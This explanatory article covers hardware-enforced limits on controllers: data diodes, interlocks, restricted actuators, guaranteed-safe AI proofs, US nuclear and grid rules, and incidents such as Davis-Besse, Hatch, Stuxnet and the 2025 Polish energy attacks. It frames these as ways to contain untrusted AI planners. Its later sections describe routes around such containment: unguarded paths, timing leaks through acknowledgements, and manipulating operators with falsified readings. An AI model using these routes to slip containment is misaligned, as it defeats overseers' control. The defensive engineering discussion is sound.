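# Limiting what a controller can physically do: data diodes, interlocks and restricted actuators

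## What does it mean to limit a controller in hardware?

A hardware-enforced limit restricts what a controller can do through the way engineers built or wired the equipment, and it holds whatever commands the controller sends. The controller is the person, computer program or AI system that decides those commands. Examples of such limits include a pressure relief valve, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a machine's guard, and a robot arm motor too weak to crush a hand. Such devices are older than computers, and some researchers now want to use them, or software modelled on them, to contain AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

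### The parts of a small plant

Many workshops have a compressed-air plant, in which an electric motor drives a compressor that pumps air into a steel tank. A gauge on the tank sends the pressure to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs the same short program over and over. The program starts the motor when the pressure falls to 8 bar (about eight times the pressure of the atmosphere) and stops it at 9 bar. The maker rated the tank for 10 bar. The tank also has a relief valve on top, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside pushes it open.

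NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial equipment. The gauge is a sensor, which measures a physical property and sends the measurement to the controller. The controller compares it with a target and works out a command. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a command into a physical effect. Valves and circuit breakers are actuators too.

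The loop exists to produce compressed air, whereas a protection system is meant to bring the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The relief valve does this with a spring. Refineries and chemical plants often use a safety instrumented system, which has sensors, a logic computer and actuators that take over when a reading crosses a preset threshold. This system is often independent of the ordinary controller, so that a controller failure does not also disable the protection.

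The safe state is not always "off". Switching off the compressor is safe because the motor stops and the pressure drains away as people use the air. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, points out that a self-driving car's controller can't be safely switched off while the car is moving. The car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a stop. Even venting the compressor's tank is safe only because it holds air. If it held chlorine, opening the relief valve would protect the tank but release poisonous gas into the room.

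### Messages, actions and force

Suppose the workshop's owner, to save on electricity, puts the compressor under the control of an AI planner, which works out a sequence of actions in advance and runs on a remote server. The owner does not want to rely on the planner behaving well, and can restrict it at several points.

One option is to use a data diode to restrict which messages pass between the server and the workshop. NIST's *Data Diode* glossary entry defines it as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If the diode points outwards from the workshop, the pressure readings reach the server but no command can come back. The planner can then only give advice, which a person in the workshop has to act on. Most ordinary programs expect some reply to what they send, so vendors sell the one-way hardware together with software that copies databases and imitates the missing server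 on each side. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes that combination. The glossary also treats the two terms as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because the hardware alone makes the connection one-way. A fault in the gateway's software can therefore garble or lose data but cannot open a return path.

A planner that runs the compressor must be able to send it commands, but the owner can restrict the conditions under which those commands take effect. An interlock does this by blocking or stopping an action unless stated physical conditions hold. A pressure switch in the motor's supply circuit can keep the motor from running above 9.5 bar, and a second switch can keep it from running while the guard over the drive belt is open. In either case, the motor stays off no matter how many times the planner sends the start command. Once the conditions hold, however, the interlock imposes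 no restriction, and the motor can run at full power.

The owner can also limit the size or speed of an action by fitting a weaker actuator. A compressor that stalls at 9 bar cannot burst a 10-bar tank, and a narrow inlet pipe slows the rise in pressure whatever the motor does. A cap like this needs no sensor and always applies. It would not protect someone with a hand in the drive belt, so the interlock on the guard is still needed.

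The restricted actuator set is the full list of physical actions that the controller can still command, including the range allowed for each. For the compressor the list is short (on or off, at no more than a certain filling rate), so it is fairly easy to work out what the worst sequence of commands could do.

### Degrees of hardware

Hardware enforcement is a matter of degree, depending on how much has to work for the limit to hold.

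The relief valve, at one end of the range, needs no electricity, signal or program. The US workplace rule for compressed-air tanks, in the eCFR (the official online edition of federal regulations), requires one or more spring-loaded safety valves that can keep the pressure from rising more than 10 percent above the tank's maximum. For the workshop's tank, that means 11 bar. The owner still has to trust that the spring has the right stiffness, that the opening is big enough, and that nothing blocks it. Because these things can go wrong, the same rule forbids any other valve between the tank and its safety valve, requires the safety valve to be installed so that nothing, including weather, can readily disable it, and calls for frequent testing.

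Nuclear engineers have tried hardest to put this end of the scale in order. IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls a component passive if it needs no external input to operate, and sorts passive safety features into four categories:

- **Category A** has no moving parts and no moving fluid. The metal cladding around nuclear fuel belongs here.
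- **Category B** allows moving fluid, such as air that circulates by itself around a hot containment wall.
- **Category C** allows moving mechanical parts, and includes the spring-loaded relief valve.
- **Category D** allows an outside signal to start a process that then runs on stored energy or gravity.

Control rods that fall into a reactor under gravity belong in category D, because some electronic or electrical logic has to release them. A relief valve is in category C because pressure opens it directly. This difference is easy to miss. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a paper on software that restricts AI agents, mentions both as examples of protection that does not depend on the controlled system working correctly. According to the IAEA, "fail-safe" means something only for a stated failure. If designers arrange the release so that a power cut drops the rods, the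 design is fail-safe for power cuts, but not necessarily for a sensor stuck at a normal reading.

It also warns that passive devices are not necessarily reliable. Some of the experts who drafted its definitions were reluctant to count check valves (one-way valves) as passive, mainly because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The group decided to define the term by how a device operates and to treat reliability separately. In a later report on passive systems, WENRA (2018), the association of western European nuclear regulators, still found no clear definition in international standards. It noted that designers apply the word to anything from a static barrier to a complex system that an electronic signal may trigger.

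Relay wiring can also stop the motor without software. When the tank reaches 9.5 bar, the pressure switch opens a circuit, an electromagnet releases a contact, and the motor loses power. An electrician with a drawing and a meter can check the whole circuit. But it works only if the switch is set correctly, the contacts actually part, the wiring matches the drawing, and nobody has bypassed the switch to avoid interrupting work. NIST groups electromechanical relays with relief valves and governors (mechanical speed limiters) as non-digital controls that may keep a process out of an undesired state when the digital system is unavailable or corrupted.

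Much of what people now call a hardware limit is a second computer. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers first automated protection with interlocks and later moved it onto digital computers. A separate safety computer can enforce conditions that would be awkward to wire, such as a pressure limit that changes with temperature, but somebody can alter its firmware, the software built into the device. In 2017 attackers used malicious software called TRITON against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to NIST, the safety system's three redundant processors detected that their code did not match, and the system shut the process down safely. The attackers had still got their code into the device that was supposed to be protected from problems elsewhere in the plant. Engineers used to keep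 safety computers physically separate from the rest of the control system. Some newer products let the two communicate or merge them into a single device, and NIST warns that combining them could give a sophisticated attacker access to both.

At the far end of the scale, a line in the controller's own program stops the motor above 9.5 bar. This is a software limit, not a hardware-enforced one. It uses the same processor, memory and usually gauge as the commands it is meant to check, so one fault can disable both the normal control and the limit. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. NIST gives an example from NASA, where staff installed a security patch on a component that controlled a large engineering oven. The reboot that followed led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, and the fire burned for three and a half hours before anyone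 discovered it.

Software limits can be much better than that. Moon and Varshney took PocketFlow, a small program through which AI agents carry out actions, and produced a machine-checked proof that it emits only permitted actions. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action from a fixed list, so the result does not depend on how clever or hostile the AI is. They list what a user must still trust, including the policy itself, the proof-checking tool and its compiler, and the match between the modelled actions and what really happens outside. The guarantee does not cover faults in the processor or the operating system, and they cite a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They also assume that every outside effect of the AI passes through the interface they checked, which they call effect exclusivity.

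The relief valve is not the best choice for every job, since it enforces only one pressure limit. The IAEA notes that active systems can perform safety functions much more precisely, and that a feature lower on its scale is not necessarily less desirable than one higher up.

### What a proof about the tank covers

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that each have three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a sound bound on the probability that it fails to.

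The tank is simple enough to do this by hand. The controller reads the pressure, *p* bar, once a second. In the world model, *p* rises by at most 0.1 in a second when the motor is on and does not rise when it is off. The specification is that *p* never exceeds 10. A check between the planner and the motor lets the motor run for the next second only if *p* is 9.9 or less. If *p* is at most 9.9, it can reach at most 10 a second later. If *p* is above 9.9 but no higher than 10, the check keeps the motor off and *p* does not rise. In both cases *p* is at most 10 after a second, and the same argument applies to every later second. So if the tank starts at or below 10 bar, the specification always holds, whatever commands the planner sends.

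The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover fires because the world model has no term for heat. Suppose a fire next to a nearly full tank heats the air inside from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius. The pressure of a fixed amount of gas rises with its absolute temperature, so the tank's pressure would rise by about a fifth, to roughly 12 bar, even with the motor off. The relief valve would still help because it opens at high pressure whatever the cause.

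Rust is a harder case. Compressing damp air leaves water at the bottom of the tank, so the US rule also requires a drain there and frequent draining. If nobody drains the water, the steel rusts and thins, and after some years the tank might burst at 8 bar. Every step of the proof would still be valid, and the relief valve would stay shut because it opens only at 10 bar. A physical limit can compensate for an effect missing from the model when that effect changes the quantity the device responds to. Rust changes the tank's strength, which neither the valve nor the gauge measures.

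Running the compressor thus weakens the tank through an unmodelled pathway, a route that the world model leaves out. Real unmodelled pathways can be much more surprising than rust. NIST describes a case involving a ping sweep, a routine scan that sends a short message to each address on a network to see what answers. Someone ran one on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, and one arm, whose controller was on standby, swung 180 degrees. A model that classed the scan as harmless data traffic would not have predicted that movement.

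Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of the problem. Under their definition, the world model must cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and overestimate them where feasible. They also suggest allowing for errors in the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For the tank, with one step a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the guarantee falls to about 92 percent after a day and 55 percent after a week. The formula is sound, but it requires a value for *ε*, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate one for an effect that nobody has thought of. More broadly, they argue that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

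Bloomfield and Rushby call the guaranteed-safe proposals speculative. They say whole systems often fail because analysts draw the system's boundary too narrowly, covering the mechanism and its operators but overlooking the wider setting. They would rather trust the AI less and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional means.

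## How does a data diode work, and where is it used?

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The transmitter is a laser or light-emitting diode that flashes in step with the data, and the receiver is a photodetector that turns the flashes back into an electrical signal. An ordinary fibre link has a second transmitter and receiver for traffic in the opposite direction, but the manufacturer of a data diode removes or disconnects them. Someone who takes over every computer on the receiving side still cannot send data back through the fibre, because that end has no working light source.

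A firewall, by contrast, inspects messages and lets through those its rules allow. It can pass traffic both ways, and it keeps unwanted messages out only as long as its software works and its owner has written the right rules. A data diode has no rules to get wrong, but its owner does have to check that the installer hasn't fitted it backwards and that no other cable, modem or radio link joins the same two networks. *Secure Network Design*, a 2012 report by Sandia National Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers this wider problem, with criteria for the physical security of cables and network equipment as well as for firewalls and data flow.

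Some products sold as data diodes have transmitters on both sides and rely on software to keep data moving one way. Two German companies, for example, use a very small operating system for this. That may be good engineering, but the buyer has to trust the operating system.

### Why ordinary programs stop working

Most programs exchange data through TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which relies on replies at every stage. Before any data moves, the sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the sender confirms. The receiver then acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends whatever is not acknowledged. The receiver also reports how much more data it has room for, so that a fast sender can slow down.

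A request to open a connection can cross a data diode, but the reply can't come back. The sender retries a few times, then gives up without sending any of the data.

A computer on a local network normally finds another computer's hardware address by sending a request, but a data diode blocks the reply. Many optical ports also shut down when they detect no incoming light, since this can indicate a broken fibre. Engineers therefore enter the address by hand, disable the light check, and use a simpler protocol such as UDP (User Datagram Protocol), which sends each packet of data without waiting for a response.

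### Making up for the missing replies

On the sending side of a unidirectional gateway, a program called a proxy stands in for the distant server. It accepts an ordinary two-way connection from the sending program, acknowledges the data, and sends the contents through the diode as a stream of one-way packets. A second proxy on the far side reassembles the contents and opens a new two-way connection to their real destination. The acknowledgement the sending program receives therefore shows only that the data reached the near side of the diode.

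Databases need a different method because a query from the office cannot cross the diode to the plant's database. An engineer who wants last week's temperatures instead queries a replica server in the office network. The gateway maintains this replica by copying new records outwards as they appear. The engineer can run any query on the replica, but it holds only the data that somebody decided to copy.

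Lost packets are harder to deal with, because the receiver cannot send back a request for them. The simplest remedy is to send everything more than once. Suppose a file takes 10,000 packets and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost. If the gateway sends the file once, about ten packets will be lost on average, and the chance that all 10,000 arrive is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If it sends every packet twice, the file is incomplete only when both copies of some packet are lost. This doubles the traffic but raises the chance of a complete file to about 99 percent.

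Error correction can be more reliable while adding less traffic. In the simplest form, the sender treats a group of packets as numbers and also sends their total, so the receiver can work out one missing packet by subtraction. More elaborate codes add two repair packets to every ten, and any ten of the twelve are enough to rebuild the originals. A group fails only if three or more of its packets are lost, which happens about once in 4.6 million groups. The file has a thousand groups, so it arrives complete about 99.98 percent of the time, with only 20 percent more traffic.

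These figures assume that losses are independent. But packets often disappear in bursts, such as when the receiving computer falls behind and runs out of memory. A burst can destroy both copies of a packet if the second immediately follows the first. Designers can spread the copies or the members of a group out over time, and they limit the sender to a speed that the receiver can always handle. They also number the packets so that the receiver can detect when one is missing, and send a regular "still here" message so that silence indicates a fault.

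The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump sends data into a secret network and lets only acknowledgements back out. More protocols work across it than across a data diode, but if attackers control computers on both sides, one computer can delay the acknowledgements in a pattern that the other reads as a message. This return channel is narrow, but the pump's owner has to estimate how much could leak through it, which is unnecessary with a true data diode.

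### A temperature reading on its way to the office

In a hypothetical power plant, a temperature sensor on the bearing of a large pump reads 71.4 degrees Celsius at 14:03:07. It sends the value to the controller, which may use it to decide whether to stop the pump. The plant's historian, a database for measurements, also stores the value with the sensor's name and the time.

The gateway's sending software reads the new record from the historian over an ordinary connection. It groups the record with others in a numbered packet and adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents and used to detect damage. The transmitter sends the packet and its repair packets down the fibre as pulses of light. On the office side, the receiving software recalculates the checksum, discards duplicates, fills any gap it can, and writes the record to the replica historian. It stores the original time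 of 14:03:07, so a graph in the office matches one in the control room even if the record arrived two seconds late.

An analyst looking at the replica notices that the bearing has been getting warmer all week and wants to slow the pump. The analyst can't send that command through the gateway, or even ask the sensor for more frequent readings, so they phone the control room, where an operator decides what to do.

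Suppose instead that the gateway's sending software crashes. The replica still holds 71.4 degrees as its latest value, and a badly designed screen might keep showing it as current. The vendor's engineer cannot log in through the diode to restart the program, so someone at the plant has to do it. If the records from the outage matter, someone there also has to resend them, because the receiving software can list the missing records but cannot request them.

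A data diode that only lets data out of the plant blocks incoming software updates. Staff often carry updates in on removable media or a laptop instead, and the diode does not protect the plant against anything harmful on those devices.

### Which harm does each direction stop?

The plant's operators in this example care most about who can affect the pump. Their diode points outwards, which stops anyone on the office network, including intruders from the internet, from sending commands or malicious software to the plant through the link. It does not keep the plant's data private, because an intruder on the office network can read whatever the gateway copies. That is usually a good trade-off for equipment whose readings are not very sensitive. People living downstream of a dam, for example, need to know how much water it is releasing, but should not be able to open the floodgates.

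A diode that only lets data out can also prevent accidents. Sandia's 2012 report lists communication errors and equipment malfunctions among the dangers of networking, alongside deliberate attacks. The ping sweep that moved a robot arm would not have reached the arm if it had been sent from outside such a diode.

Classified networks use the opposite arrangement, with the diode pointing inwards. This use came first. Government agencies developed data diodes in the 1980s and 1990s so that classified networks could receive information from less secret ones without any risk of sending secrets back the same way. A malicious file can still enter with the legitimate data and delete or corrupt whatever it reaches, but it can't send data out through that link.

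A buyer therefore has to know which harm matters more, because fitting two diodes in opposite directions doesn't protect against both. Data can then pass both ways, and an attacker may be able to send commands through one diode and receive replies through the other. The pair can still be useful if a separate system checks what passes through each diode, but the protection then depends largely on those checks.

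With an outward-pointing diode, the owner of the workshop's compressor would not have to predict the AI planner's commands or prove anything about them. However, the person in the workshop could do as much damage by following a persuasive but mistaken recommendation as a bad command could.

### The rules for US nuclear plants

The US cybersecurity regulation for nuclear plants does not require data diodes, although people often describe plants as legally required to use them. eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* gives the text of section 73.54 as of July 2026. Each plant must provide "high assurance" that it adequately protects its digital systems against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat, the level of attack that NRC requires plants to withstand. The section covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and supporting equipment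 whose compromise would harm those functions. It calls for layered defences and the ability to detect attacks, respond and recover, but does not mention data diodes or one-way links.

Plants set out their one-way links in the cybersecurity plans that they must all submit for NRC's approval. NRC OIG (2026), the commission's inspector general, notes that these plans are specific to each site and that plants typically build them from published guidance. One source is Regulatory Guide 5.71, first issued as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010). Its model network has five security levels, from 0 for the outside world to 4 for the most important safety and security systems. Data may flow only one way from level 4 to level 3, and from level 3 to level 2. A computer at a lower level may not initiate communication with one at a higher level. In a plant like the one above, the bearing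 temperature could pass down to the office, but the office could not send a request back up.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, published the industry's own template, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 2010. According to *What Is NEI 08-09*, by the security company Tripwire, plants that follow the template separate the most important levels from the rest with "one-way deterministic devices". "Deterministic" here means that the direction of flow is fixed and does not depend on a decision about each message.

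Neither document is binding in itself, and a plant can propose another method. But section 73.54 requires each plant to carry out and maintain its plan. If the approved plan specifies a data diode, the plant can't quietly replace it with a firewall. Many plants are therefore obliged to use one-way links, though the law doesn't require every plant to use them.

NRC revised Regulatory Guide 5.71 in February 2023 to clarify its advice on layered defences and take account of inspections and recent attacks. Larger changes came in 2026, mostly for new reactors. In March, NRC published Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules meant to suit a wide range of reactor designs. A plant with a Part 53 licence can follow either section 73.54 or section 73.110. Section 73.110, listed in eCFR as *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*,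 requires "reasonable assurance" instead of high assurance and scales protection to the harm an attack could cause. It doesn't mention one-way links either.

The NRC's guide to the new section, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), is less strict about data diodes. Under the guide, the most critical systems should sit in simple zones whose network does not extend beyond their physical boundary, and data diodes "may be used" to help enforce this. The guide also accepts that some tasks may need remote access or control, but the plant must then specify the conditions and make sure that the connection gives attackers no path to a serious accident or break-in.

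A data diode that carries only readings outwards is ideal for remote monitoring, but remote control needs at least one path inwards. Designers have to protect that path by other means or make sure that no command sent along it can cause serious harm. They are more likely to succeed if they start early. Sandia's *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) sorts a reactor's systems into security zones by the importance of their functions, and says this work can begin while designers are still laying out the main systems. The March guide also recognises protections that do not rely on digital systems, such as a pressure safety valve.

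In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed letting new applicants under the older licensing rules also choose section 73.110. The proposal would keep the performance standard in section 73.54 for existing plants, but a revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would cut about 19 percent of the security controls the guide lists. NRC says the cuts would put the focus on safety and security over general good housekeeping. The draft revision is one of thirteen guides that NRC released on 23 June, according to its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

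According to the proposal, no plant has ever notified NRC of an incident under the regulation written specifically for cybersecurity events. Plants have used the general safety and security reporting rules instead, so the lack of notifications is not evidence that the defences work. NRC now wants to drop the separate notifications.

The proposal was apparently still pending in late October. The NRC had just finalised a rule on the use of government test data in licence applications. Both came from a 2025 executive order, and gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, called the test data rule the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order.

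### The rules for the North American grid

On the grid, a data diode can also change which rules apply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards for the computers that run the high-voltage network. Some of the requirements apply to medium-impact systems, the middle of three categories, only if they have "External Routable Connectivity". A system has this connectivity if a device outside its electronic security perimeter, the boundary drawn around its network, can access it "via a bi-directional routable protocol connection", according to the definition quoted by Alrich (2017), a consultant who writes about the standards. A routable protocol, such as the Internet Protocol, can carry messages from one network to another.

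The definition of External Routable Connectivity covers only access through a "bi-directional" connection. If a substation's only outside connection is a data diode that sends readings to the utility's office, nobody outside has that kind of access to its computers. By the wording of the definition, the substation has no External Routable Connectivity, even though data leaves it all day. The utility gets the security benefit and avoids the cost of complying with the requirements that depend on such connectivity.

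The idea is older than this definition. T&D World's *NERC Recognizes Security of Unidirectional Communications* describes a compliance notice in which NERC explained when utilities could treat a hardware-enforced one-way link as "non-routable". According to the article, such links let information out with no risk of an attacker reaching back over the same path. Other paths remain unprotected, so a substation with a diode on one cable and a forgotten modem on another is still open to attack.

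External connectivity can be hard to classify even without a second cable. Alrich discusses multiplexers (devices that combine many communication lines into one) that receive routable messages and pass them on to older equipment over serial lines. The equipment doesn't use a routable protocol, but whether it has external connectivity depends on what the multiplexer does with the messages, which makes this setup much harder to classify than a data diode.

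NERC's definition of connectivity for low-impact systems, whose failure would do the least damage to the grid, once similarly required a direct, two-way connection. NERC (2016) proposed a replacement that dropped both conditions and covered any routable communication crossing the site boundary, except some time-critical signals between protective devices. Readings sent out through a data diode would then count, so fitting one would no longer take the site outside the definition, though a utility could still use it to control access. By 2019, Alrich was calling the two-way version for low-impact systems the "former" definition.

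## What have data diodes and isolated networks failed to stop?

When harm reaches equipment behind a data diode, either data travelled backwards through the diode or something reached the protected side by another route, such as a contractor's infected laptop. Replacing the diode can fix only the first problem.

No official account of data travelling backwards through a working data diode appears to be public. That is unsurprising given how the device works, but it is weak evidence that it has never happened. Agencies that protect secret networks and most companies have little reason to publish their failures. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant interviewed in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), pointed out that non-nuclear facilities do not make their unusual events public. Isolated computers can leak small amounts of information through unintended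 physical emissions, such as radio waves, sound or heat.

There is far more evidence, including several detailed official reports, of harm arriving by an unguarded route. But in the best-known cases, nothing suggests that a data diode was installed on that route. These cases therefore show how isolation fails and where a diode might have helped, but not how often attackers get around installed diodes.

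### Two nuclear plants with connected networks

On 25 January 2003 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, infected the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The owner's corporate network had a firewall that blocked the type of traffic the worm used, but a consultant who supplied some of the owner's software had a separate data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. According to NRC (2003), the worm came from the consultant's company over this line. It then spread from the corporate network to the plant's network, where the flood of traffic stopped the computers from communicating.

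The operators lost the safety parameter display, which shows the reactor's most important readings, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. This made their work harder, but the NRC did not consider the event significant, because the control and protection functions kept working. The reactor had been offline since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its lid, and the display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003).

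The plant's network had no one-way link to protect it from the corporate network, and the company installed a firewall between the two only afterwards. The protection systems may have been better protected, because the NRC said in a statement quoted by OODA Loop (2003) that its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data.

A data diode that only let data out of the plant's network would have stopped this worm, as long as the consultant's line still ended on the corporate side. A diode that only let data in might not have, because the worm spread over UDP, which needs no reply.

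The company had also missed two warnings. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. In February 2002, an NRC order had alerted plants to outside connections that bypass their defences, but the company's information technology staff dealt with it without telling the plant's engineers what they had done.

A software update, not malicious software, caused the shutdown at the Hatch plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008 an engineer installed the update on a business computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, without knowing that the new software would synchronise data in both directions. Krebs reported that restarting the business computer reset the data on the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut down the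 Unit 2 reactor, which stayed off for 48 hours.

According to the plant's first report to the regulator, however, the water level really did fall (NRC, *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008*, 2008). The reactor was at full power when it lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces the water it boils into steam. It shut down automatically, and the level dropped to about 60 inches below the zero mark on the gauge, which is about 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Emergency pumps restored the level. The two accounts would be consistent if the reset interrupted the feedwater supply, but the plant was still looking for the cause when it filed this report.

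Hatch is probably the strongest argument for a data diode among these cases. The business computer was meant to monitor the control system, and a diode could have let the readings through while blocking the reset. The company's technicians already knew that the two systems could communicate both ways but had not yet acted on it. After the shutdown, engineers physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

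A diode at the edge of the plant would have been less useful at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where a reactor shut down in August 2006 after two water pumps failed. Krebs reported that heavy traffic on the plant's internal control network had locked up the pumps' controllers. Whatever caused that traffic, a diode does not restrict communication between machines on the same side of it.

### Stuxnet and the isolated plant

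Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software designed to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed and break easily. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attack routines in the software. The more complex one interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from their frequent breakdowns. The 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia also targeted a protection system.

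Computers that run such equipment usually have no connection to the internet, a separation engineers call an air gap. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, contractors and employees carried Stuxnet across the gap on infected USB drives. Course material from the University of Arizona suggests only that outside contractors may have brought the drives in. This more cautious account seems wiser, since Langner notes that there is no information even on how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

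The damage Stuxnet caused is also uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than the usual rate of breakage, and they thought Stuxnet could have been responsible. But the centrifuges were an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably, and Langner warns that the problems international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had a different cause.

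None of these accounts mentions a data diode on the route into Natanz, and one would not have stopped a USB drive that somebody carried past it. Langner regards the enthusiasm after Stuxnet for air gaps, antivirus software and security patches as a sign that people had misunderstood the attack. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an air gap as a complete defence, but it does not mean that Natanz would have been just as safe with an internet connection.

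### A private network in Poland

The most recent case shows how easily people can mistake a private network for an isolated one. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, published its first findings a month later.

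According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, remote access to the wind and solar farms was open to the internet, so these sites were not effectively isolated. The attackers damaged the equipment that linked the farms to the grid operators, who could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and even losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At the large heat plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program, and customers kept their heating.

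As a partial safeguard, the grid operators typically require communication with such sites to pass through a serial link, an older and simpler type of connection that carries a narrow range of control messages. CERT Polska believes this makes it less likely that someone who takes over a wind farm can use it to attack the grid operator's network.

The incident at a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 people, took much longer to understand. A steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped on the same morning. Staff restarted them before any customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way, so the plant assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the incident only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because of events elsewhere that day, and spent more than three months reconstructing what had happened.

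In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the attack to one of the wind farms. The attackers had moved from there to the heat plant through a private cellular network that a grid operator used to communicate with both. The energy industry treats such networks as secure and isolated, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The settings on this network let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that the same arrangement was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

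Neither of CERT Polska's reports mentions a data diode. At the wind and solar farms, a diode that let only readings out would have blocked the grid operator's commands as well as the attackers'. These sites usually have no staff, so the operator could not have phoned someone to flip a switch instead. The diode would have permanently ended remote control, which the attackers ended only temporarily. A diode might have suited the smaller heat plant better. If the grid operator needed only readings from the plant, a diode would have closed this route, but if the operator also had to send commands, the plant needed some other protection.

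CERT Polska recommends treating a private cellular network as no more trustworthy than the internet if the plant's owner cannot check how it is set up. It also advises owners to allow only the connections they need and to include these networks in security tests.

### The routes that stay open

Someone knew about the connection in each of these cases, although engineers often blame forgotten connections. Someone at Davis-Besse's owner had arranged the consultant's line, technicians at Hatch had found the two-way link, and the grid operator in Poland managed the cellular network. These people either weren't responsible for the equipment at risk or hadn't yet closed the connection. A useful list of connections therefore has to cover several departments, and often several companies. After the worm, Davis-Besse began requiring its network staff to document every external connection.

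Malicious software can also get in during maintenance, when contractors plug laptops into equipment that has no network connection of its own. A laptop infected at one customer's site can carry the software to the next.

Refusing updates leaves every known flaw in place, while accepting them means letting files in. An update would have protected Davis-Besse from the worm, but an update caused the trouble at Hatch. Staff can scan the files on a separate computer first, but that computer also needs regular updates to recognise new threats.

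The software around a data diode can also have flaws. If the diode carries data into the protected network, a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the program that opens it and take over the computer. None of the cases above involved such a flaw, so there is little evidence of how common this is.

An outward-pointing diode does not stop someone from influencing a plant through the people who act on its readings. Suppose an intruder on a power plant's office network alters the readings copied there through the diode, so that a healthy pump appears to be overheating. An analyst sees this and phones the control room to ask the operator to stop the pump. If the operator does so, the intruder has stopped the pump without sending any data back through the diode. The operator can prevent the mistake by checking the pump's own gauge, which the intruder cannot reach. This works only if operators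 check every time, even if the analyst is usually right.

### What attackers lose

Defenders of one-way links can accept all of this and still argue that the remaining routes are much harder to use. If a plant's only connection is a diode that only lets data out, an attacker has to get a person or an object into the building, or mislead someone who works there.

The Polish attacks support this reply. The attackers disrupted more than 30 sites in one morning without visiting any of them. To do the same with USB drives, they would have had to get one into every site and hope each worked as planned. At the smaller heat plant, they spent more than a week exploring the network before they struck. Software on a USB drive can't report back from an isolated plant over the network, so its makers need to know a good deal about the equipment in advance.

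Still, when an attack requires someone to be physically present, that person need not be the attacker. If the usual account of Stuxnet is right, the people who carried it into Natanz worked there, and they may have had no idea what was on their drives. One-way links make attacks slower and harder to repeat across many sites, which is a large benefit for an ordinary power company but less reassuring for a plant that a determined government has singled out. Langner argues that less well-funded attackers could manage similar attacks too.

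### Planning to disconnect

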